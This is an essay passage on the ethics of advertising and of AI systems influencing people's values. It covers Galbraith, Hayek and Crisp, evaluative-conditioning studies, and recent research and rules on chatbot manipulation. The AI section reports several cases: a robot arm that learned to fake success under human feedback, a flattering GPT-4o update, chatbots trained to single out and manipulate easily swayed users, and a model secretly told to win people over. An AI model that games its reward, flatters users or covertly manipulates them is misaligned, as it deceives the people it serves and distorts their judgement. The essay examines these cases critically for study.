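Some advertising simply informs people. A greengrocer who chalks "Oranges, £2 a kilo" on a board gives passers-by a fact they can use, whatever they care about. Other advertising attaches feelings to a product. John Waide calls this "associative advertising" in one of the essays that Vaidya introduces in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*. It links a product with things people deeply want, such as friendship, esteem or power, although the product seldom provides them. Advertising may also change what people care about. A girl who sees thousands of slim models may come to think thinness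 is important, whichever brand of jeans she buys.

A single advertisement can inform viewers, appeal to them through association and help change their values. Sunstein describes a credit-card company that emphasises its low introductory rate, which is information, and shows happy, elegant people with their new purchases, which works by association. A viewer who sees enough advertisements like this may also come to care more about owning new things. Only this last effect is a change of values, because a preference for one credit card over another isn't a lasting, general concern.

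### Are invented wants worth satisfying?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that advertising undermined the usual case for producing more goods. The argument of Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Producing more goods is urgent only if the wants they satisfy are urgent.
2. A want is urgent only if it is "original with" the person who has it.
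3. In a rich society, production itself creates many wants, because people copy their neighbours and because producers advertise.
4. So the fact that more production would satisfy those wants doesn't make it urgent.

Galbraith imagines a man who wakes every morning and is filled by demons with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. If the demons come uninvited, we should applaud anyone who finds him the goods. But if he has been cultivating the demons himself, he might ask whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith adds that nobody has to tell a hungry man he needs food, and he thinks a want can't be very urgent if advertisers can create it.

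The economist Friedrich Hayek rejected the second premise in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), arguing that probably only food, shelter and sex are innate wants, and that people learn to want everything else from one another. Nobody felt a need for novels before novels existed, and Hayek had learned his own taste for Jane Austen. Schools even employ writers to give children a taste for literature. Hayek argued that if learned wants were unimportant, almost everything we call culture would be too.

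This is a good objection to the premise as Galbraith states it. He judges a want by whether people would have it if nobody had influenced them, which is much like letting the earlier self judge under the endorsement criterion. That test would count against Daniel's love of jazz as well as a craving for silk shirts. Galbraith could say that he objects only to wants created by people who profit from them, but that could still count against wanting to read Jane Austen, since publishers profit from her novels.

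Hayek also denied that any particular producer can determine what particular consumers want, arguing that producers compete with one another and that consumers pay more attention to their friends than to any producer. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could determine people's wants. That concession is closer to the bypassing criterion, because consumers would then have no say in what they wanted. It also makes the dispute depend partly on how powerful advertising is.

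### Would buyers disown the desire?

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, argues that advertisers seldom violate anyone's autonomy. In one of his examples, a commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a product for grey hair, makes him want to look young again, and he rushes out to buy a bottle. Following Frankfurt, he counts this desire as his own if he accepts it. He disowns his desire for a steak sauce whose irritating commercial has fixed its name in his mind. But people often buy advertised products repeatedly without regret, which he takes as a sign that they accept most of the desires advertising gives them.

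Arrington also denies that advertisers usually control their customers. In his view, controlling another person's behaviour means intending to bring about every condition needed for it that isn't already in place. Brainwashers do this, but a cosmetics company relies on people already wanting beauty or adventure when it offers them a lipstick.

Crisp replied in 1987 in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*. He has no objection on grounds of autonomy when someone reads about a sale and buys a jacket because he likes its colour and style. He then imagines a different commercial for Grecian Formula, in which a man who uses it holds a position of authority and is surrounded by admiring women. The buyer will say he wants to look young, but according to Crisp, his real reasons are unconscious desires for power and sex, which the buyer could not accept as good reasons for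 buying the product.

Crisp thinks many of us strongly want others not to manipulate us without our knowledge and for no good reason. We would therefore reject a desire if we learned that an advertiser had produced it in this way, even if we still felt it. Crisp uses the same test to distinguish brainwashing from a liberal education. A student can learn that she holds a belief because of her education and still think it true, whereas a victim of brainwashing could not accept such an explanation.

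Arrington relies mainly on endorsement, though he uses a demanding version of bypassing when he discusses control. Crisp objects to hidden influence that bypasses a person's decisions, and he identifies it by asking whether the person would endorse the desire after learning how it arose. This test is close to the one Christman later proposed. It handles repeat purchases better than Arrington's does, because a successful campaign could produce both the purchase and the buyer's contentment with it.

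But some buyers wouldn't mind. A woman who learns that she prefers a perfume because of the actress in the commercial may not care and keep wearing it. Crisp suggests that if people lack the desire not to be manipulated, this may be evidence of profound manipulation. If we always treated indifference that way, a buyer who didn't mind could never count against his view.

Both philosophers mention values only briefly. Arrington grants in a note that if advertisers deliberately moulded people's basic desires, they would to that extent be controlling them. His defence therefore covers advertising that leads someone to want a lipstick, but not advertising that convinces them that beauty is what matters in life. Crisp ends by asking whether advertisers, including those who only inform, impose a system of values in which the goal of life is to consume.

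### Liking by association

Crisp assumes that linking a product with something attractive can make people want it without any decision on their part. Psychologists study a simple version of this, evaluative conditioning. In an example from *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023), people see an unfamiliar brand of soda with a pleasant picture, and may then like the soda more. In 2010 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues pooled 214 studies of the effect. *When conflict influences liking* gives their average as a d of 0.52, which is about as large as the estimated effect of wording on moral judgements before researchers corrected that estimate for publication bias.

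Hofmann and colleagues found stronger effects among people who had noticed which things were paired. *Learning to Dislike Chocolate* similarly reports that the effect on people's stated attitudes was weaker, but still detectable, when they had little awareness of the pairings. An effect without any awareness is more doubtful.

In a 2001 study, Michael Olson and Russell Fazio asked people to watch a stream of images for certain targets while cartoon creatures appeared next to pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. People came to prefer the creatures paired with pleasant things, even when they didn't seem to have noticed the pairings. *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, a preregistered replication with 1,478 adults by Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2020), found a small effect among people counted as unaware by the original study's criterion, but no effect under three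 other criteria.

Other experimenters make the pairing hard to notice by showing images very briefly. Two experiments in *Subliminal influence on preferences* (Heycke, Aust and Stahl, 2017) found conditioning when people saw an image for a full second while hearing a pleasant or unpleasant sound, but not when the image appeared too briefly for most people to register it.

In *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients*, patients gave higher ratings to faces they had seen next to a face they liked, although they did no better than chance when asked which faces had gone together. This is some evidence that pairings can influence people who don't notice them, but the patients may have noticed the pairings at the time and forgotten them. People could likewise still be influenced by commercials they noticed as children and have since forgotten.

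If conditioning works mainly on people who notice what a product is paired with, it is less like a drug than Crisp's argument suggests. But noticing the pairing may protect them no better than being told about a default option protects people from its influence. A man can see that an advertiser has put a beautiful woman next to a car and still like the car more because of her.

These experiments measured how much people liked faces, creatures and snacks, usually within the same session. The review *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023) lists the effect's relevance to everyday life among the field's most important open questions. Conditioning experiments provide little evidence that advertisers can make people care about status, which is a much larger change than making them like a soda.

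### Messages nobody sees

Arrington and Crisp both mention a New Jersey cinema that reportedly sold far more ice cream after flashing advertisements too briefly for the audience to see them. Crisp treats the customers as a clear example of people who acted without making a decision. The best-known version of the story comes from James Vicary, a market researcher who announced in 1957 that hidden messages had increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola at a New Jersey cinema. In 1962 he admitted that he had too little data to mean anything, and nobody has replicated the result.

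Subliminal messages may still have small effects in a laboratory. In 1996 Charles Trappey pooled experiments on subliminal advertising and found that its correlation with consumers' choices was only about 0.06. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand at students, who became more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. This fits Arrington's view that advertisers direct desires people already have. There is no good evidence that subliminal messages have changed anyone's values.

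### Possessions and thinness

The best evidence that advertising changes values comes from research on materialism. Psychologists usually measure materialism by asking people how much they care about money and possessions and how much they think these bring happiness or success.

In 1978 Marvin Goldberg and Gerald Gorn showed four- and five-year-olds a television programme, which for some of the children included commercials for a toy. They then asked the children whether they would rather play with a nice boy without the toy or a not-so-nice boy with it. Children who had seen the commercials were much more likely to choose the boy with the toy, but this may show only that they badly wanted the toy that day.

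To look for a more lasting effect, Suzanna Opree and colleagues questioned 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 twice, a year apart. They reported in 2014 that children who had seen more advertising became more materialistic. The children's desire for advertised products seemed to explain the change. If so, many particular wants may add up to a general concern with having things. However, this was not an experiment, and researchers can't measure every difference between families. For example, families who leave the television on may also talk more about shopping.

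Research on thinness is also mixed, and most of it covers the media in general. In 2008 Shelly Grabe and colleagues pooled 77 studies and linked seeing images of thin women with women being less satisfied with their bodies and more invested in their appearance. In 2013 Christopher Ferguson pooled a larger set and concluded that such images don't affect most people but do affect some, particularly women who are already unhappy with their bodies. Both findings can be right if the average effect comes mainly from a vulnerable minority.

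### How much advertising sells

In 1997 Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also accepted that some advertising is manipulative.

Later research on sales mostly supports him. Economists measure advertising's effect by its elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when a company advertises 1% more. In 2011 Raj Sethuraman and colleagues reviewed 56 studies and found an average short-term elasticity of 0.12, so a company that doubled its advertising would sell about 9% more. In 2021 Bradley Shapiro and colleagues studied television advertising for 288 brands and found a typical elasticity of only about 0.01, so doubling it would raise sales by about 1%. They concluded that most of the companies were spending too much on television advertising.

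A small effect on sales doesn't rule out a larger one on values. These studies measure what happens when one brand advertises more while other advertising stays much the same. If every car company teaches people to judge one another by their cars, the effect won't appear in any one company's sales figures.

Tobacco advertising seems to affect how much people smoke. When Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 high-income countries in 2000, they found that comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking, while partial bans had little effect. The United States adopted a partial ban in 1971. According to a history quoted in Vaidya's collection, it took cigarette commercials off television and radio, the companies moved their advertising to print and billboards, and cigarette sales reached new records.

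### Oranges, perfume and a toy

The greengrocer's board passes almost every test. It gives people a reason to buy that they can check at the till, and the greengrocer doesn't need passers-by to consent before he shows them the price of oranges. He also doesn't have to mention that oranges are cheaper across the road. Tibor Machan, another of Vaidya's authors, compares this with job applicants, who aren't expected to list their rejections. Writing "£1.99" would exploit a small bias, since people pay too much attention to the first digit, but few customers would blame him for it.

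A truthful advertisement can still exploit a weakness. Crisp imagines a liquor store manager who puts up an informative billboard opposite a rehabilitation centre for alcoholics. Even if the billboard is accurate and the patients fully understand it, the manager wrongs them because he has targeted the people least able to refuse.

The perfume advertisement is harder to judge. Suppose it shows an actress walking out of the sea at dawn, and everyone who sees it knows the scent won't make their life like hers. It doesn't deceive them about the perfume, but they may underestimate how much it affects them. It gives them no argument and may work by conditioning. They can't easily avoid it on billboards, so they haven't really consented to it, but those who buy the perfume will often be happy with it. Theodore Levitt, whom Arrington quotes, defends such advertising by arguing that people who buy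 cosmetics want hope and adventure as well as a smell.

Levitt has a point about this customer, who knowingly buys a small fantasy. If the advertisement manipulates her at all, the wrong seems slight, and one commercial probably doesn't change her values. Waide objects to associative advertising because of the virtues and vices it encourages, not because it deceives people or reduces their autonomy. That is a fair worry about a lifetime of such advertisements, but it concerns what people come to care about more than how advertisers influence them.

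Suppose a toy company shows five-year-olds a commercial in which the popular children have a certain doll and a girl without one plays alone. In 2004 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that children younger than about eight generally don't understand that advertisers are trying to persuade them. The five-year-olds therefore can't discount the commercial's message as an adult would. The company also exploits their fear of being left out and relies on them to nag their parents. The commercial need not contain a lie, since every child in it may really enjoy the doll, but it suggests that friendship depends on owning one.

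The parents who taught their toddler to share could expect her to agree with them later, but the company has no similar reason to think a girl will be glad it taught her to judge other girls by their dolls. It is also the only one of these three advertisers that could plausibly shape a value before its audience can examine that value.

Vaidya suggests that people's objections to targeting children sometimes reflect the harmfulness of the product. A campaign that used popular cartoon characters to sell carrots would bother far fewer parents than the same campaign for sweets. But if the carrot campaign showed children shunning a boy who didn't eat carrots, it would exploit the same fear as the doll commercial, and Vaidya would have the same complaint about the method.

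### A small push on everyone

Each advertisement may do very little, but people see a great many of them. If advertising as a whole made the children of a country more materialistic by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.1), nobody would notice the change in any one child. But if materialism follows a bell curve, the share of children above the level that previously marked the top 2.3% would rise to about 2.9%. In a country with ten million children, roughly 60,000 more would be above that level.

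The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has a good estimate of the real one. In 2013 Jean Twenge and Tim Kasser compared surveys of about 355,000 American high school seniors from 1976 to 2007. The students tended to be more materialistic when advertising made up a larger share of the economy, but also when instability, such as unemployment and divorce, was higher. Because so many things changed at once, it is hard to tell how much advertising contributed.

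Hayek thought producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" were only one part of the environment that shapes people's wants. Competition does limit each producer's influence on which car someone buys, because car companies' messages about brands partly cancel out. But the companies share the message that a car shows what kind of person you are, and competition doesn't offset it, because no car company advertises walking as an alternative. Hayek also expected the example of other people to offset pressure from any one producer. If advertisers have influenced those people too, their example may strengthen the shared message instead.

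This doesn't make every advertiser a manipulator. Like the hundred strangers who each offer Gandhi one pill, the companies may have no common plan, and a perfume company that shows an actress in the sea isn't trying to make a nation vain. Advertising is more like traffic fumes. Each driver does almost no harm, and nobody intends the smog, but a city may still reasonably limit traffic. Similarly, a government could limit the total amount of advertising without proving that any particular advertisement was manipulative. Quebec has banned most commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980, and Sweden doesn't allow television commercials aimed at children under 12. Such bans have the real drawback of covering harmless commercials as well as exploitative ones, but officials don't have to decide which values children ought to have.

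## The lines drawn for AI systems, and what has been measured

It is much harder to find out how AI systems influence people than how a toy company advertises to five-year-olds. Anyone can watch the commercials, but conversations with AI systems are private and no two are the same.

Suppose Helen, who couldn't sleep before phone calls to her father, had gone to a chatbot instead of a therapist. Every evening for two months she asks it whether she is being selfish. It always answers that she isn't, that her father is controlling, and that she owes him nothing. By the end she calls him once a month, no longer minds what he thinks, and sleeps well.

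A friend might have told her the same things, but a friend with odd views about families influences only a few people. A single AI system can talk to hundreds of millions. *Who's in Charge?* cites over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in 2025. If such a system's advice about parents leans slightly towards independence, everyone who asks gets advice with the same lean.

An AI system can also adapt its answers to each person, but it is less clear how much this adds to their persuasiveness. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages an AI system had tailored to people's personalities were more persuasive than other messages. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects of personalisation in much larger experiments on political opinions. The systems in those experiments persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive systems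 tended to be less accurate.

### How training can reward influence

An AI system may learn to influence people without anyone having planned it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which reinforces whatever earns a high rating. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a virtual robot arm that researchers trained with human feedback to pick up a ball. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to have succeeded.

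A chatbot can learn to flatter people if they rate flattery highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI attributed this partly to having added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Real people who are easy to manipulate may be harder to identify, but a developer who tests a system only on typical users could miss this kind of manipulation.

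*Who's in Charge?* reports that real users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Choosing answers by the model's scores didn't much change how common risky answers were, so the model didn't strongly reward them, but it didn't discourage them either.

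Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use:

- Incentives: influencing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
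- Harm: the influence is bad for the people it affects.

Researchers can look for incentives to manipulate by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to its reward. If a path to the reward runs through a user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. The diagram doesn't show whether the system has learned to do so. A chatbot may also manipulate people without any such incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on. Incentives are still worth looking for, because developers can change them. However, a fix for short-term manipulation may encourage a slower kind. Some platforms have considered rewarding their recommender systems for users' long-term behaviour, partly to discourage clickbait, but this also gives a system more time to change what people want.

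Intent, in the sense that separates a systematic pattern from an accident, doesn't require a mind. Baron and Klenk hold that even people can manipulate without a conscious plan. If flattery stopped winning Helen's approval and the chatbot switched to another way of winning it, that would be a sign of intent.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Hansel's sulking, however, fits neither description. It is also hard to say what Helen would have to know for the chatbot's influence not to be covert. She can read its answers, but she doesn't know how its training made them likely, and its designers may not fully understand this either.

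If we test for manipulation by asking whether the person was harmed, we again have to decide whose standard to use, because Helen thinks she is better off and her brother doesn't. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that chooses maths exercises for pupils would then be manipulative whenever it taught them anything.

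### What developers ask of their systems

Anthropic's constitution for its AI system Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's 1996 standard for emotions. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

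Helen's chatbot might pass that last test, since it hid nothing from her. It would do worse on accuracy, because it knew her father only from her side of the story. Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking, and this chatbot did neither. The constitution allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. This standard works well for someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't care to learn programming, but less well for Helen, because her reflections now start from values that the chatbot helped to give her.

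The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on the influencer's aims. The assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. It may write political arguments for a broad audience, but may not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. It should also support people's relationships with others and avoid flattery. The rule against flattery does more to protect Helen than the rule about agendas, which doesn't clearly cover her case. A chatbot with no agenda could have changed her values just by agreeing with her every night.

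Both documents rely on the system to interpret ordinary language. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this approach "values-as-text" and object that it doesn't commit to any view of what values are or how they fit together. The objection is fair for a phrase like "endorse on reflection". Courts can decide what a vague phrase in a law means, but no court will rule on what Helen would endorse. The documents also don't show how the systems actually behave.

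### What the European Union forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower but carries large fines. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

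Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for interpreting these bans, the harm may be physical, psychological or financial. A company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone, since a system may learn manipulative techniques in training. The bans allow lawful persuasion. The Act's preamble also protects ordinary lawful advertising, and psychological treatment to which the patient has explicitly consented.

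The chatbot's conversations with Helen almost certainly fall outside Article 5. Even if they impaired her judgement, the effects are that she sleeps better and her father gets fewer phone calls, which are very unlikely to count as significant harm in the legal sense.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticised the June 2023 draft for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. They argued that preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system that distorts someone's preferences now could affect what they do much later. They wanted the Act to ban AI systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. The final text still refers only to behaviour and decisions. It might cover a slow change of values that ended in a harmful decision, but after several years it would be very difficult to prove that the system was the cause.

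They are right about the gap, but their remedy would be hard to apply. They define a preference as any mental process that gives someone a sense of liking or disliking something, which includes Finley's taste for jazz. To say that a system had distorted this taste, a regulator would need some idea of what Finley ought to have liked. It would be safer to ban certain methods, such as hiding who is paying for the advice, whether those methods affect what people buy or what they value.

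The table compares the three sets of rules by the five criteria.

| Criterion | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing rational agency | Forbidden | Forbidden as "psychological manipulation" | Forbidden if it distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely |
| Exploiting biases or weaknesses | Forbidden | Forbidden in political targeting; rules against flattery and isolating users | Covers age, disability, and social or economic situation, with the same limits |
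| Deception | Forbidden, including misleading emphasis | Forbidden, including selective emphasis | Forbidden, with the same limits |
| Lack of consent | Not a test by itself | Not a test by itself | Matters mainly for medical treatment |
| Outcome the person would not endorse | Used to judge reliance | Not a test by itself | Replaced by significant harm |

None of them makes consent the main test, which is sensible for conversations because people who ask for advice can't approve every argument in advance. But it leaves a gap when the topic changes, as when Helen's questions about sleep became questions about what she owed her father.

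### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looks for distorted values among Claude users. The researchers randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as most programming conversations, which left about 110,000. A stronger model then rated these. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

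The study uses an idea of authenticity that the researchers link to Carl Rogers's approach to psychotherapy. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgement for theirs may disempower them even if it is meant to help. Transcripts seldom show a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For values, this means that the user leaves moral judgements to the system.

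The rubric has four levels. At the lowest, the system helps the user work out what matters to them. An example of the mild level is a user who asks once whether it was wrong to stop answering someone after three dates and gets a firm yes. An example of the moderate level is a user who asks repeatedly whether she was selfish in a quarrel about her sister's wedding. At the severe level, users treat the system's moral judgement as better than their own. Helen's nightly questions would probably count as moderate or severe.

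The chatbot's claim that she owes her father nothing counts against it under the rubric because the chatbot introduced that moral judgment itself. If she had already believed this and the chatbot had only agreed, the rubric would treat the exchange as harmless, which seems too generous. Someone with a half-formed resentment may end up with a settled value if a chatbot tells her every night that she is right.

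Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but more than one in 10,000. At that rate, if people had 100 million conversations a day, between 10,000 and 100,000 of them would have this potential. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

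The researchers also used a second rubric for values to look for distortion that had actually happened. It requires evidence that the user adopted a moral view from the system and later regretted or disowned it because of the system's influence. If the evidence is unclear, the answer is "unknown". The rubric excludes "genuine moral learning", in which the user thinks about the system's view and makes it their own. Signs include arguing back, feeling relieved by the new view, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me".

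By this standard, the researchers found no actual distortion of values in the main sample. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Excluding moral learning is reasonable, since otherwise Anna's change of mind about meat would count as damage if a chatbot had given her the arguments. But the signs are poor evidence of how a change came about. Helen feels relieved and would say that she decided for herself, and Elsa would say the same about jazz. A user who says "you convinced me" may simply have heard a good argument. The rubric detects influence that people come to regret, so it would be less likely to detect a system's influence the more completely that system had changed someone's values.

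The researchers acknowledge this, and add that people may regret a conversation without returning to say so. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person cared about different things later. They also used Claude to rate Claude's conversations. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that leaves room for many mistakes. The study therefore measured how often people hand over moral judgements, but showed little about whether their values changed.

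### An adviser with a hidden goal

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, and "manipulation" for the kind that deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason. In their view, manipulation always harms people by the way it works and may also harm them by its results. They measured the two separately.

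The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and concerned public policy, investment or health. In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others discussed the policy with the AI system, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. The instructions were to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive anyone or make up facts with the rest. Afterwards people rated the policy again, and could sign a petition or donate some of their bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented.

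Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the system's responses when the instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

More manipulation didn't reliably produce more change. In the policy experiments, both versions of the system moved people's beliefs more than the cards did, but neither version clearly did better. The system was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions sometimes did worse than the cards. People were also less likely to change their minds in conversations where the system appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may put people off, or the system may have used them more with people who were already resisting.

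Both versions of the system concealed their goal, so on the accounts of Belohrad and Whitfield both were manipulating people. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding guilt trips and scare tactics to an influence that was already hidden, and it doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective. To test the effect of the hidden goal, researchers would need a third version that told people at the start which side it was on.

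These experiments measured beliefs, preferences and choices. Someone who moves imaginary money into a riskier fund may have the same goals as before but expect a higher return. Support for a policy is closer to a value, but the researchers asked about it only once more, right after the conversation, so the results don't show whether any change lasted.

### Did anyone's values change?

In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, with advice from ChatGPT that argued for one answer or the other. The advice influenced people's moral judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its effect. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated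 its answers more highly. Their situation is close to Helen's, but the study examined people's views of one quarrel, not how much they care about getting on with others.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured values themselves. In each of three rounds, 200 adults read a dilemma, wrote advice about it, and filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In the second round, some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed answer compiled from all three. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus, which concern one's own life more than other people's, but the shift was temporary.

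A temporary shift is not yet a change of values. The conversation may have reminded people of some values they already held, as a funeral makes people think about their families. The comparison is still useful because both groups got their ideas from AI systems, so the conversation itself seems to have made the difference.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reaches a stronger conclusion, as its title indicates. In a separate 2024 study of beliefs, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that people who had argued with an AI system about a conspiracy theory still believed in it less two months later. But a belief can last because nobody has offered the person new evidence. To show that a value has changed, researchers would also have to find the new concern in situations the person never discussed with the chatbot.

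Both studies of values tested brief conversations, but people may use the same assistant every day for years. A better test would give some people a chatbot that favors family loyalty and others one that leans against it, then measure their values a year later. The result would be worth knowing because the chatbots might change people's values, but that possibility also makes the experiment hard to justify ethically.

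### The opposite mistake

Developers could avoid most of these dangers by building systems that try not to influence anyone's values, but Ammann warns that such systems can also obstruct legitimate changes of value. Daniel, for example, fell asleep at his first jazz concert. An assistant that respected his existing tastes would never have suggested a second one, and if it had chosen most of what he listened to, he might never have learned what his friend heard in the music.

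Some obstruction would come from reluctance to give an opinion, since people often improve because someone they respect disagrees with them. Under the rubric in *Who's in Charge?*, the best answer to someone thinking of leaving a partner over a hobby they don't share is to say that only they can decide and ask what matters to them. That is good advice about hobbies, but it would be a poor answer to a man who asks whether he should read his daughter's diary, because a decent friend would tell him not to.

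Ammann also worries that AI systems will simplify people's values. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's example of people who start counting their steps for their health and end up caring about the number. A system that can measure only clicks or ratings may serve whatever produces them until people lose sight of what they originally wanted, even if no one deceives them.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values in more detail, including people's reasons for holding them. A system could then try to distinguish between someone who has reconsidered what matters and someone whose values have drifted under pressure. They say this work is still mostly theoretical. The approach also can't avoid influence altogether. In one of their examples, an assistant finds out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The user may always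 have thought so, or the assistant's question may have given them the idea.

An assistant can influence people's values and still leave them in control. It could tell Daniel that he will probably dislike the next few records, explain what his friend hears in them, and stop suggesting them if he asks it to. Helen's chatbot could have told her that it had heard only one side and asked what her brother would say.
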